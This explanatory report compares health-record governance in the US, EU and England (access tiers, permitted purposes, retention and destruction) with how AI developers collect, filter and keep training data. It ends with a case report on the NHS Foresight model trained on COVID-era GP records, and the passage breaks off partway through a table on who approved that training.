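# Health-record governance as a model for limiting what AI developers collect, train on and keep

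## How health records and AI training data are handled

Health-record governance is the set of rules and offices through which a health system decides who may see a patient's data, what they may do with it, and when it must be disposed of. It relies mainly on three controls. *Tiered access* sorts data into levels by sensitivity, with stricter conditions at each higher level on who may use the data and where. *Purpose limitation* forbids anyone holding data collected for a stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. A *retention schedule* lists how long an organisation keeps each kind of record and what happens to it afterwards.

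Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also hold data about people. They train general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, on web text, documents, computer code and, in some cases, conversations with users. Calls to limit what developers collect and keep reflect several concerns. The most obvious is privacy, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, including private details. Another is consent, because someone who published a web page in 2014 did not agree to its use for AI training. Some people also worry about hazardous knowledge, such as laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen, which could harm people who appear nowhere in the data. Finally, regulators need to know what went into a model to hold its developer accountable.

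### One patient's record

When a patient in England sees his general practitioner (GP) about a cough, the GP decides what to enter in his electronic health record, the digital file of one patient's diagnoses, treatments, tests and notes that a care provider keeps. If she refers him for a scan, the hospital opens its own record. *Appendix II*, the retention schedule of the code of practice for English health records, describes what is probably the most common arrangement today, in which each organisation keeps its own records and can grant the others "view only" access.

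Using patient records for research or planning, rather than for the patient's own care, counts as secondary use, and a different person or group decides whether to allow it. *Data Access and Governance* (2026), a handbook chapter, describes how American academic medical centres give this job to an "honest broker", a person or team that takes researchers' requests, removes identifying details and manages the sharing agreements. The chapter proposes that the broker check how easily someone could recognise patients from ordinary data, and that genomic sequences, psychiatric records and HIV status go to a governance committee. A researcher who gets approval typically signs a data use agreement, a contract stating who may use the dataset, for what purpose, under which safeguards, and when they must destroy it.

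The research copy can be either de-identified or pseudonymised. De-identified data lacks direct identifiers such as names, though the person may still be recognisable from what remains. Pseudonymised data replaces the identifiers with a code that links all of one person's records, so a researcher can see that a cough in March and a biopsy in May belong to the same patient. Medical research often needs that link, but it also makes patients easier to recognise, because a long sequence of dates and treatments fits fewer people than a single visit does. Even without a code, an unusual diagnosis combined with an unusual series of procedures may point to one patient. For that reason, *Data Access and Governance* argues that the simpler American method of de-identification, which removes 18 categories of identifier, is not a sufficient safeguard for text that will train a language model.

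Under NHS England's *Records Management Code of Practice* (2021), providers keep most original records for eight years after the last treatment, and GP records for much longer. If the man's cough turns out to be cancer, the hospital keeps his record for 30 years, or until eight years after his death.

RDaSH's *Destruction of patient records procedure* requires staff at one NHS trust in northern England to review records that reach their deletion date before they are destroyed. Once a year, the information governance manager lists the records due for deletion, and staff from the service concerned mark each one to retain, retrieve or destroy. Anyone who wants to keep a record past its date must choose a reason from a list, such as a potential legal claim or exposure to asbestos, or write in another reason, which the manager can question. The head of the service authorises the decisions. The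 Caldicott guardian, the senior person responsible for the confidentiality of patient information, then authorises them again together with an information governance group. Technicians delete the entry only after both authorisations, and they keep the patient's NHS number, name, date of birth and dates of care.

Records can be kept past the dates in the schedule. Archivists may preserve a record permanently, for instance because the treatment was pioneering. Public inquiries, including the one into COVID-19, have halted all destruction until they issue guidance. Some record systems cannot erase individual files, and under *Appendix II* expired records in those systems need only be made inaccessible when the system is retired. Erasing the hospital's file also does not erase the research copy, which is kept until the date in its own agreement.

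### One web page

A training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting raw data through filtering and training to a finished model and its stored copies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a pipeline. The team built a family of models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Their models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, but the stages are broadly typical.

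Suppose a woman keeps a blog about recovering from a stroke. A crawler, a program that fetches and copies web pages, visits it for Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers start from. Common Crawl adds several billion pages a month. She can refuse at this point through robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, or by sending a legal request. Common Crawl (2025) published its list of such requests after finding that many of the archive's users did not know about them.

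Website owners can block future crawls more easily than they can get old copies deleted. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* describes a removal request that began in July 2024 and that the archive's lawyer said in December was about half complete. According to Search Engine Journal's *US publishers demand Common Crawl stop scraping their content*, the American publishers' trade body questions what blocking a crawler achieves while years of archived pages remain available for training, and it wants crawlers to obtain permission first. At present, a blogger who doesn't object is treated as having agreed. Requiring permission would bring the web closer to the honest broker system for health records, in which data is released only after someone approves it.

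The developer then cuts the archive down. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive pages and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed repeated text, a process called deduplication, starting with exact copies, then near-copies that differed only in something like a header, then long passages repeated across pages. That left 9.7 billion documents, fewer than one in 25 of those collected. The order of these steps varies between developers. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that removed exact copies before most other filtering, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion in one step.

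Developers remove duplicates to avoid wasting computation, but this also affects control over the data. If another site has copied the blog post, deduplication may keep that site's version and drop the blogger's own, so a later search for her address would miss it. The team also partly reverses the deduplication by repeating the text it rates highest up to seven times in the final mix.

Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the pages into 480 bins, using 24 topics and 20 quality levels. The levels rank pages by how useful they are for training, regardless of sensitivity, so they only superficially resemble a hospital's access tiers. The team came closer to a health-style control when they screened a separate collection of academic PDFs for personal information, based on whether each document was of a type meant for public dissemination. They kept a conference paper naming its authors and their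 employers but removed a bank statement with the same details. This screening removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. The filters they list for web pages mostly concern spam, length, repetition and language. Some developers do screen web text for content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model that screens for "policy-prohibited data". The stroke blog would probably pass either test, since its author meant people to read it.

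Tokenisation then splits the remaining text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each a number. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 32 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in this stage. Later training uses smaller and more carefully chosen data: mathematics, code and long documents, then worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks in which the model is rewarded for success.

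During training, the developer saves logs of the run and, at intervals, checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights. By the end, the blog post may be in the crawl archive, the developer's cleaned pool and the final training mix, and every checkpoint made after the model processed it may carry some trace of it. The developer can restrict or delete each stored copy as long as no one else holds it. Ettinger and colleagues released theirs to the public, so outsiders can inspect the pipeline, but the team can no longer recall the copies.

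### One chatbot conversation

When a user types a conversation directly to an AI company, the first copy is stored in the company's own logs, and the contract largely determines what happens to it next. *Data Access and Governance* advises hospitals buying AI services to insist on clauses that bar the vendor from training on their data and from keeping prompts containing patient information after the session ends. According to the chapter, major providers include the no-training clause as standard in their enterprise contracts but not in their default terms. The same sentence about a stroke could therefore be handled differently depending on whether a doctor typed it under a hospital's contract or the patient typed it at home.

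If the company keeps the conversation for training, it will usually use it in the later stages, as an example of what people ask. A conversation can also influence a model without being in the training mix. Ettinger and colleagues used WildChat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to help train their quality filter to recognize good text, so those conversations affected which web pages the model learned from. Deleting one of them afterwards would not restore a page the filter had already rejected.

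### The weights as a further copy

Before training starts, a developer can delete a record much as a hospital would, by finding the file and erasing it. After training, the model's weights contain no separate file to erase, but they may hold memorised passages, and lawyers and regulators disagree about the legal status of weights that do.

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), is the reference point for personal data in the European Union. The board rejects the claim that training always makes personal data anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide this case by case. If a developer trained unlawfully on personal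 data but can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, EU data protection law no longer governs its operation. If the model still contains personal data, the original breach may affect whether using the model is lawful.

Copyright courts have split on the similar question of whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In July 2026 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against the music generator Suno. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported that the company may no longer use certain songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that, because people could get the songs back out, the court found that the model contained copies of them, much as an MP3 file holds a compressed copy of a recording. That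 contradicts an English High Court ruling in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty has gone to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The US National Institutes of Health treats a model trained on controlled-access genomic data as a "data derivative", which means the model stays under the same restrictions as the data.

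### The controls beside the pipeline

The table sets the three controls against the stages where a developer could apply them.

| Stage | Tier | Purpose | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Refuse sources too sensitive to hold | Record why the author published or supplied the data | Date the raw copy |
| Filtering and mixing | Sort by sensitivity before documents merge | Admit only data that fits the stated use | Delete rejected and surplus copies |
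| Logs, checkpoints, archives | Restrict them like the data behind them | Require approval before reuse in another model | Set review dates |
| Finished weights | Restrict who may hold or query the model | Restrict what users may do with it | Withdraw the model, or retrain without the data |

The first three rows describe work that records managers already do, but on a far larger scale. The controls in the last row act on the whole model at once, so none of them can be applied to the stroke blog alone.

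Some AI models are trained on health records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the de-identified histories of 118 million patients. The histories come from Cosmos, a database pooled by health systems that use software from the American company Epic. Each diagnosis, prescription, test result and interval of time becomes one or more tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105. The models learn from these tokens, not from prose, to predict what happens to a patient next. A council elected by the participating health systems oversees Cosmos, and only systems that contribute data may use it.

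Even so, Comet doesn't fit easily with the idea of an approved purpose. Waxler and colleagues tested it on 78 tasks, from predicting strokes to forecasting hospital admissions, without training it specifically for any of them. The same problem arose in England with Foresight, a model trained on patient records that had been opened up for COVID-19 research. Both models are at least limited to medicine, and their builders know which database the data came from and who controls it. A developer of a general-purpose model starts with billions of pages from authors it has never dealt with and sells a product for almost any use. The evidence has to show which of the three controls still work under those conditions, and at which stage of the pipeline they stop working.

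## What health-data rules require: access tiers, permitted purposes and retention

American, European and British rules all combine access tiers, permitted purposes and retention dates, but they emphasize different ones. The main US privacy law has detailed access tiers but very little on how long to keep a record. The European Union's new health data regulation concentrates on permitted purposes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and runs large data repositories, has firm rules on destroying research copies, and in 2025 it extended them to AI models.

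### Access tiers

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. A hospital can release a record in three forms, and the conditions are less strict for forms with less identifying detail.

| Form | What the hospital removes | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
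| Identifiable record | Nothing | Those who need it for treatment, payment or running the service; researchers with the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board |
| Limited data set | 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and record numbers | Recipients who sign a data use agreement, for research, public health or healthcare operations |
| De-identified data | 18 kinds of identifier, or whatever an expert considers necessary | Anyone, for any purpose |

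Suppose a 93-year-old woman enters hospital on 12 March 2024 after a stroke. A limited data set can keep that date, her date of birth, her town and her full ZIP code, so a researcher can still work out how long she stayed and whether strokes cluster in her area. In return, the researcher promises not to identify or contact her, to protect the data and to report any misuse.

Safe Harbor de-identification removes much more. The hospital has to cut the admission date to "2024" and replace her age with "90 or older". It can keep the first three digits of her ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify her. The alternative is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training considers who will receive the data and what else they could compare it with, then documents why the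 risk of identification is very small. The expert may allow exact dates that Safe Harbor forbids, or require the hospital to remove a rare diagnosis that Safe Harbor would allow.

Once a dataset passes either test, the Privacy Rule stops applying to it. Under HIPAA, the hospital can then sell the data, and the buyer can train any model on it and keep it indefinitely. The bottom tier is therefore a weak pattern for AI training data, because all the control depends on one judgement at release. Nobody has to reassess the dataset later, even though leaks of other databases may make it easier to match to named people.

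HIPAA's tiers also depend on who holds the information. They generally don't cover what a patient types into a consumer chatbot, because the developer isn't a doctor or insurer and isn't working for one. A comparable scheme for AI developers would need to apply its conditions to the data regardless of who holds it.

Within the identifiable tier, HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" rule. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more information than the task needs. It must decide which staff need which parts of the record, write standard procedures for routine disclosures and review unusual ones individually. A billing clerk may need the code for a brain scan but not the notes of a conversation about the patient's marriage. The hospital can't send out an entire record unless it can justify why the task needs all of it.

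The minimum necessary limit doesn't apply when a provider requests a patient's record, or sends it to another provider, for treatment. A doctor often can't tell in advance which old result will matter, and a missing allergy could kill the patient. A developer of a general-purpose model also can't know beforehand which web pages will improve the model, but that is a poor reason to exempt it from such a limit. The medical exception covers one patient's record, which goes to someone with a professional duty to that patient, and it exists for the patient's benefit, while the author of a web page gets none of those assurances.

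NIH uses a simpler division for research data. Anyone can download open data, while a committee reviews each request for controlled-access data before releasing anything. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that NIH identified more than 40 repositories that fit its definition of controlled access, and that an internal working group found in 2021 that the repositories lacked a common framework for managing risk. NIH introduced common standards in September 2025, with the security rules due to take effect on 25 February 2026 (NIH, 2025). When Jacobs presented the standards in April, the date for the security rules had moved to 1 April and the date for the transparency rules had moved to the autumn.

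A draft policy published in December by NIH (2025) would require NIH-funded researchers to protect 11 types of data, including genomic data, personal health data, precise location, individual clinical trial data and images of the face or head. Institutions could share these data openly only if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it, or if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and a review had found very low risk. The draft also sets a useful minimum for controlled access. A repository would have to confirm who its users are, review their requests in advance, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a security standard, so simply asking users to register would not be enough.

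Under the draft, institutions consider whether releasing data outside the list could harm a group, for instance by exposing stigmatising traits. This goes further than HIPAA's lists of identifiers, because a dataset that identifies no individual can still give an employer or insurer grounds to discriminate against everyone with a particular ancestry. The same reasoning could justify restricting hazardous technical text that contains no personal information.

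NIH also has a procedure for moving data to a less restricted tier. Under its guidebook for controlled-access repositories, staff who want to remove controls have to explain why the dataset needed them before and no longer does. They also need evidence that participants agreed to uncontrolled sharing and that someone reviewed the risk. NIH currently won't consider such requests for human genomic data or several related types. Developers sorting training data would need a similar procedure, because an automated classifier will put some harmless pages in a restricted tier.

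In Britain, researchers increasingly work in secure data environments, controlled computing platforms where they can analyse data without taking it away. The people who run these platforms judge access with the Five Safes, a framework that statisticians at the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

- *Safe projects:* Is this an appropriate use of the data, with some public benefit?
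- *Safe people:* Do the researchers have the training and accountability to use it properly?
- *Safe settings:* Does the platform prevent unauthorised access and copying?
- *Safe data:* Has the provider reduced the identifying detail as far as the project allows?
- *Safe outputs:* Could the results reveal anything about an individual?

The platform's operators consider the answers together. They can give researchers pseudonymised records with exact dates because the researchers can't download them, but a file for public release has to be safe on its own. This is more flexible than a fixed set of access tiers, so two requests for the same dataset can properly get different decisions. The British government added separate guidance for genomic data in July 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) covers how organisations should make this data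 available to approved users.

The last of the five questions leads to an output check, a review of everything the researcher wants to take out. A reviewer might find a table showing that one man in a small town has a rare cancer and ask the researcher to merge the town with its neighbours. This kind of review works well for tables and graphs but badly for trained models, because nobody can tell by reading a billion weights whether they reveal the man's diagnosis. The reviewer has to attack the model instead, trying to extract personal data from it, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would also fail.

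### Permitted purposes

NIH assigns permitted purposes to a dataset when researchers deposit it. NIH (2016) provides four standard categories based on what participants agreed to: general research, health or biomedical research, research on a specific disease, and other. The depositor can add conditions, such as use by non-profit organisations only. Researchers who want the data write one or two paragraphs describing their project, and a committee checks that the project fits the dataset's category and conditions. NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement, the contract for controlled-access genomic data, limits researchers to that project. They must submit a new request to use the data for anything else. NIH publishes the project description with the lead investigator's name.

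This works because most studies have a fairly narrow question. If participants agreed to diabetes research, the committee can refuse a project on depression. A model with many uses, like Comet, is harder to match to a label. NIH could release data labelled for general research for training such a model, but a disease-specific label would seem to rule out the training, or at least most of the finished model's uses.

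The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) takes a more centralised approach. It creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for sharing health records across member states and opening them to secondary use. Hospitals and other data holders must make data available, so the list of permitted purposes sets many of the limits that individual consent sets elsewhere.

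Article 53 permits secondary use of health data for public and occupational health, policymaking and regulation, official statistics, teaching in health and care, scientific research related to health, and improving care. Only public bodies can use the data for public health, policymaking and statistics. Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, to set worse terms for jobs, insurance or credit, or to advertise. It also forbids using the data to develop harmful products, such as tobacco, weapons or services designed to be addictive, or for activities that conflict with national ethical rules.

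Article 53 of the European Health Data Space regulation allows training, testing and evaluating algorithms as a form of health research. The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high standards of care, medicines or devices, with the aim of benefiting people such as patients and health professionals. A company building a model to detect strokes on scans should be able to meet that condition. It is difficult to see how a company could meet it by adding hospital records to the training data of a general chatbot, even if some users would later ask the chatbot about strokes. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary groups algorithm training with scientific research, which is closer to the text than the website *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, which presents it as a separate purpose.

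A company, university or public body that wants the data applies to a national health data access body for a data permit. The applicant explains the purpose, the expected benefit, the data required and the safeguards. The access body normally has three months to decide and can take another three in some cases. It provides anonymised data unless the applicant shows that the purpose requires pseudonymised data. An applicant who needs only a statistic can request it in anonymised form, without getting access to the records.

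Permit holders then work in a secure processing environment. Only people named in the permit can enter, the operator logs what they do, and they can download only non-personal data. In *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework*, Scott (2026) calls this a "permission layer" on top of existing data protection law. The article also describes contracts under which companies can still lawfully send data abroad, so Scott's claim that mixing European and non-European health data will inevitably break at least one EU law seems too strong. The more immediate constraint is that a company can't take the records out of the environment and add them to its own dataset.

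The regulation has no separate rule for model weights. A company that trains a model inside the environment can take the weights out only if they count as non-personal data, which again depends on the European Data Protection Board's case-by-case test for anonymous models. The access body can punish a permit holder who uses patient records for a forbidden purpose, such as setting insurance premiums. But if the model leaves as an anonymous product and another company buys it, the permit no longer gives the access body any obvious control over how the buyer uses it.

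Individuals can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Once they opt out, access bodies can't include their identifiable data under new permits, although member states can make exceptions for some important public purposes. Existing permits continue, because removing people partway through a study would change its results. A patient who opts out the day after an access body grants a ten-year permit could therefore remain in that dataset for the whole ten years. To keep their data out of a training dataset, patients have to opt out before the access body grants the permit.

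None of this is in operation yet. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, the law entered into force in March 2025 and applies generally from 26 March 2027, with a further stage on 26 March 2029, when most of the rules on secondary use start. The rules for genomic data, clinical trial data and research cohorts follow in March 2031. The regulation is therefore good evidence of what legislators consider workable, but it doesn't yet show how access bodies will treat an application to train a large model.

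### Keeping records and destroying copies

In health-data rules, "retention" covers both the minimum time a hospital must keep a patient's original record and the maximum time a researcher can usually keep a copy. This makes it easy to borrow the wrong rule for AI.

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Privacy policies, authorisations and similar paperwork | At least 6 years |
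| HIPAA | Medical records | None; other federal and state laws decide |
| Medicare conditions for hospitals | Medical records | At least 5 years |
| English NHS code | Most adult records | 8 years after last treatment |
| English NHS code | Most children's records | Until the 25th birthday, or the 26th if treatment ended at 17 |
| English NHS code | Mental health records | 20 years, or 10 after death |
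| NIH agreement | A researcher's copy of genomic data | 1 year, renewable, then destruction at project end |
| European permit | The copy in the secure environment | Up to 10 years, extendable once by up to 10; deletion within 6 months of expiry |

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep their own compliance documents for six years. People often mistake this for a requirement to keep medical records that long. HIPAA requires hospitals to safeguard medical records for as long as they have them, but doesn't set a date for disposing of them. It also doesn't require the agreement for a limited data set to have an end date, though institutions can add one.

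The long minimum retention periods for clinical records protect the patient. An old scan may help a doctor interpret a new one, and a child injured at birth may need the record to bring a claim as an adult. The hospital still has the original of a research copy, so destroying the copy doesn't harm the patient and removes a place from which the data could leak. A developer's copy of a web page is like the research copy in that it isn't the only record of anyone's treatment, so the reasons for keeping clinical records a long time don't apply to it.

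A developer has other reasons to keep training data, such as answering a regulator's questions or finding out why a model has reproduced someone's address. Researchers have a similar need, since other scientists may want to check their results. At the end of a project, NIH requires a researcher's institution to destroy all copies and versions of the data, including those in the cloud, but the institution can keep encrypted copies of the minimum needed to comply with the law, journal policies or its own retention rules. It can use those copies only to support the published findings. If the researcher wants to ask a new question, even one within the original project, NIH has to approve a new request.

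This exception distinguishes between keeping data for inspection and keeping it for use, which a simple deletion date does not do. The agreement's security and confidentiality terms still apply to the encrypted copy until someone destroys it.

The NIH guidebook sets a separate 30-month retention period for logs of who downloaded what, with 12 months in active storage and 18 in an archive. It also limits each approval to 12 months, so the log of a download can outlast the approval and let investigators trace a leak discovered later. When the approved use ends, the researcher and an official at their institution must both confirm that they have destroyed the data. NIH largely relies on their word, because a signed form can't show that nobody copied a file to a laptop.

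### When the copy is a model

On 28 March 2025, NIH applied these rules to generative AI through its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). The notice has large consequences for anyone who trains a model on NIH's controlled-access human genomic data.

The notice begins with existing law, which already barred researchers from sharing controlled data or its derivatives with anyone NIH hadn't approved. NIH explains that this ban covers public AI tools, so a researcher who pastes a participant's genetic data into a commercial chatbot breaks the agreement even if the company never trains on it.

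NIH classifies generative models developed by approved users, including the model weights, as data derivatives. The agreement defines a data derivative as data derived from controlled-access datasets. Its examples are imputed datasets, in which software has filled in missing genetic information, and single-letter variations in DNA. A neural network isn't much like either, but the definition also includes any data that NIH explicitly designates, so the agency could add models without rewriting the agreement.

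Researchers can carry on developing generative models if NIH has approved that use. They can share a model or its parameters only with collaborators who are also approved users. They can't keep the model after the project closes, and the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, says in its own advice that they must delete it at closeout. Until NIH issues further guidance, researchers who want to continue using a model can apply to renew an expiring project.

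Under this classification, NIH doesn't have to establish whether a particular model has memorised anyone's genome, a problem that troubles other regulators. It only has to know what the model was trained on, which the researcher has already declared. This makes the rule easy to apply and hard to dispute, and it gives researchers a strong incentive to keep controlled data out of any model they hope to publish.

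It also means that a large model that can recite participants' DNA faces the same restrictions as a small one that has learned only broad statistical patterns. Other scientists need their own approval to examine a published model, and after closeout the model may have been deleted. The exception for encrypted copies refers to the minimum *data* needed to support a finding. The notice flatly prohibits retaining models and doesn't mention the exception, so a university might lawfully keep the genomes but still have to delete the model trained on them. This looks backwards if the aim is to hold less personal information, but it makes more sense if the main worry is that a model is easier than a genomic database to pass around unnoticed.

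The agreement similarly bars the sale of controlled data and its derivatives but allows companies to develop commercial products from the knowledge they gain. A company could therefore use a model trained on the data to find a drug target and sell the resulting drug, but it couldn't sell the model.

The notice doesn't define "generative", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model that only predicts disease risk from a genome, even though such a model might also reveal who was in its training data. If a researcher further trains a freely available language model on controlled data, the modified weights would appear to be a derivative, while the original remains unrestricted. It is also unclear from the notice whether the restriction applies to artificial genomes generated by the modified model, or to a second model trained on them. NIH could treat each as a further derivative,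 but if the restriction passes down indefinitely, it will eventually cover material with no detectable trace of any participant.

The rule's reach also depends on which contract the researcher signed. The notice concerns genomic data. NIH's guidebook contains standard terms for a wider group of repositories, and its ban on passing controlled-access data to others doesn't mention derivatives. By contrast, NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires people building tools and infrastructure for repositories to destroy data derivatives at closeout, even where the genomic policy doesn't apply. It gives the same two genetic examples and doesn't mention AI models. A researcher training a model on brain scans could reasonably be unsure whether NIH would regard the weights as data.

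NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued on 30 May, described the restrictions as a temporary pause on sharing and retaining models. NIH asked what risks leaks of memorised data pose for large genomic datasets, which privacy technologies could reduce those risks, and what else might help at any stage of a model's life. The comment period closed on 16 July 2025, and NIH includes the comments in its list of *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

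The draft policy of December 2025 sets requirements for data types, consent and security but doesn't mention generative models. It does address imputation servers, which raise some of the same issues. An imputation server holds a reference collection of genomes. A researcher uploads incomplete genetic data, and the server compares it with the collection, fills the gaps with likely values and returns the result, so the researcher benefits from the controlled genomes without receiving them.

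NIH currently permits imputation servers only in limited circumstances, and those servers must delete the data after seven days. It asked whether approved users should be able to run their own, provided that they protect the underlying genomes from disclosure and known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and use a server funded or operated by a federal agency. A model that people can query but not download works in much the same way. If NIH accepts user-run servers on these terms, it would have a precedent for letting researchers offer access to a model without sharing its weights.

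Even conventional controls can meet considerable resistance. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, released in 2026, contains 142 submissions on the draft. In the first, the neuroscientist Lucina Uddin objects that the federal security standard effectively stops poorer institutions from sharing data because they can't meet it. Susan Tapert, a professor of psychiatry who leads several large studies, supports protecting participants but argues that the standard was written for sensitive government information and is excessive for de-identified research data. Both have a direct interest in easier access. Still, cost is a serious objection to any tier system, because institutions that can't afford the restricted tier may stop sharing or leave the work to richer ones.

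The Association of American Universities (AAU) asked what the draft means by protecting data "throughout the data lifecycle". It was asking about the early stages, before researchers have validated their data, but the phrase is also unclear about later stages, when the data may have been used to train a model. In comments summarised in AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. That would let researchers check each other's models without releasing them, though someone would have to pay to maintain both the environment and the models after the original project ended.

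As of early December 2026, more than 20 months after the notice, NIH doesn't appear to have published the promised guidance on generative models or finalized the draft policy. A team that has trained a generative model on controlled genomic data can therefore keep the model only while its project stays open, which means reporting to NIH and renewing its access every year.

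## Case report: COVID-19 patient records and the Foresight model

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. Some of the records came from GP practices, which had supplied them to NHS England, the body that runs the health service there, for COVID-19 purposes only. Doctors' organisations objected when they learned of the training, and NHS England paused the project in June 2025.

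The campaigners who complained about Foresight accept that the model never left NHS England's computers. The dispute is about whether training a model that can forecast almost any disease counted as COVID-19 research, and who should have decided that before training began.

### GP records with one permitted purpose

In 2020 the government directed the NHS to collect GP records for work on the pandemic. Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, told NHS England's board that it could share this data only for COVID-19 research. medConfidential, which campaigns to keep medical records confidential, describes the collection in its complaint *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) as the entire coded GP history of every patient who hadn't opted out at their surgery. The codes cover information such as diagnoses and prescriptions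 but not the doctor's free-text notes.

Patients in England also have a national data opt-out, which covers uses of their confidential information beyond their own care. NHS England didn't apply it to the pandemic data, so people who had opted out nationally but not at their surgery were still included. medConfidential accepts that an exception for the pandemic made this legitimate. But the exception only covers pandemic work, so if Foresight fell outside it, NHS England had no obvious reason to ignore those patients' choice. The researchers couldn't have excluded these patients themselves, because they couldn't see who had opted out.

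### How Foresight works

The national model grew out of a smaller one trained on hospital records. *Foresight* (2022) describes that earlier model, which five clinicians tested on simulated patients. For the national version, the team used eight datasets from NHS England's secure data environment, including GP data, hospital admissions and vaccinations. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and included more than 10 billion medical events of over 40,000 types.

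Foresight learns much as Comet does, by predicting the next code in a patient's history, which includes markers for the date and the patient's age. Given a new history, it can generate many possible continuations. If 12 of 100 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the researcher can estimate the patient's risk over that year at 12%.

*NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) described Foresight as using Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and reported that Meta had no access to patient data. The project slides, *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), show that the team used only Llama's architecture, the design of the network. They started from random weights and gave the model its own vocabulary of medical codes. The model has 243 million weights, making it much smaller than commercial chatbots, and training took four days on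 eight graphics processors.

Everything in Foresight's weights therefore comes from NHS records. If a regulator ordered the team to remove the influence of the GP data, they could delete the model and train another on the remaining datasets without losing anything learned from outside the NHS. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to discard far more unrelated training to do the same.

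### Was it COVID-19 research?

The team's stated aim was to predict the direct and indirect effects of COVID-19. Ellershaw and colleagues planned to test predictions of about 1,500 diseases for the 30 days after an infection and for all of 2023. They would check whether accuracy varied with age, sex, ethnicity or the phase of the pandemic, and compare the model with a much simpler statistical method. They state repeatedly in their slides that the data was available only for COVID-19 research.

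If any illness in 2023 can count as an indirect effect of the pandemic, the restriction to COVID-19 excludes almost nothing, because everyone in England lived through it. Indirect effects are still a legitimate subject. Hospitals postponed operations and people stayed away from their GPs, so the pandemic probably affected many patients who never caught the virus.

The project also had aims beyond COVID-19. The first of the three aims listed in the slides is to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data at scale, and the third is to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data to improve all patient care. An earlier poster, *Foresight-SDE*, lists the model's applications as forecasting demand, predicting individual risk and emulating clinical trials. The May 2025 press release, as published by NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre in London, promised a shift towards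 "more preventative healthcare at scale".

The case study lists expanding "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future step, which suggests that NHS England and the team recognised the limit. They seem to have applied it to the questions they would ask the model. But the training produced a general predictor of disease, and nothing in the weights restricts it to COVID-19. Whoever controls access to a model like this has to enforce any purpose limit for as long as the model exists.

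### Who approved the training

Foresight came under the data agreement for a project on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, which dates from 2020, and had no agreement of its own. The applicant was Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research using health data, and its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre ran the project for a consortium of universities. According to medConfidential, NHS England's public register shows that the project received 49 linked datasets.

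Consortium members could run other studies under this agreement. They sent each proposal to the centre's own Approvals & Oversight Board, which could approve it, approve it with conditions or reject it. The centre then published a plain-English summary on its website. The average wait was a month. medConfidential says that more than 100 projects passed through this process without going to NHS England's independent advisers.

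Two groups would ordinarily advise on a request for GP data. The Advisory Group for Data is NHS England's independent panel for data requests in general. The Profession Advisory Group represents GPs and includes members from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for GPs. The table shows what each group considered, based on the minutes and register entries that medConfidential cites.

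| Check | Umbrella agreement | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Profession Advisory Group | Discussed in June 2020 and July 2021 | No recorded review |
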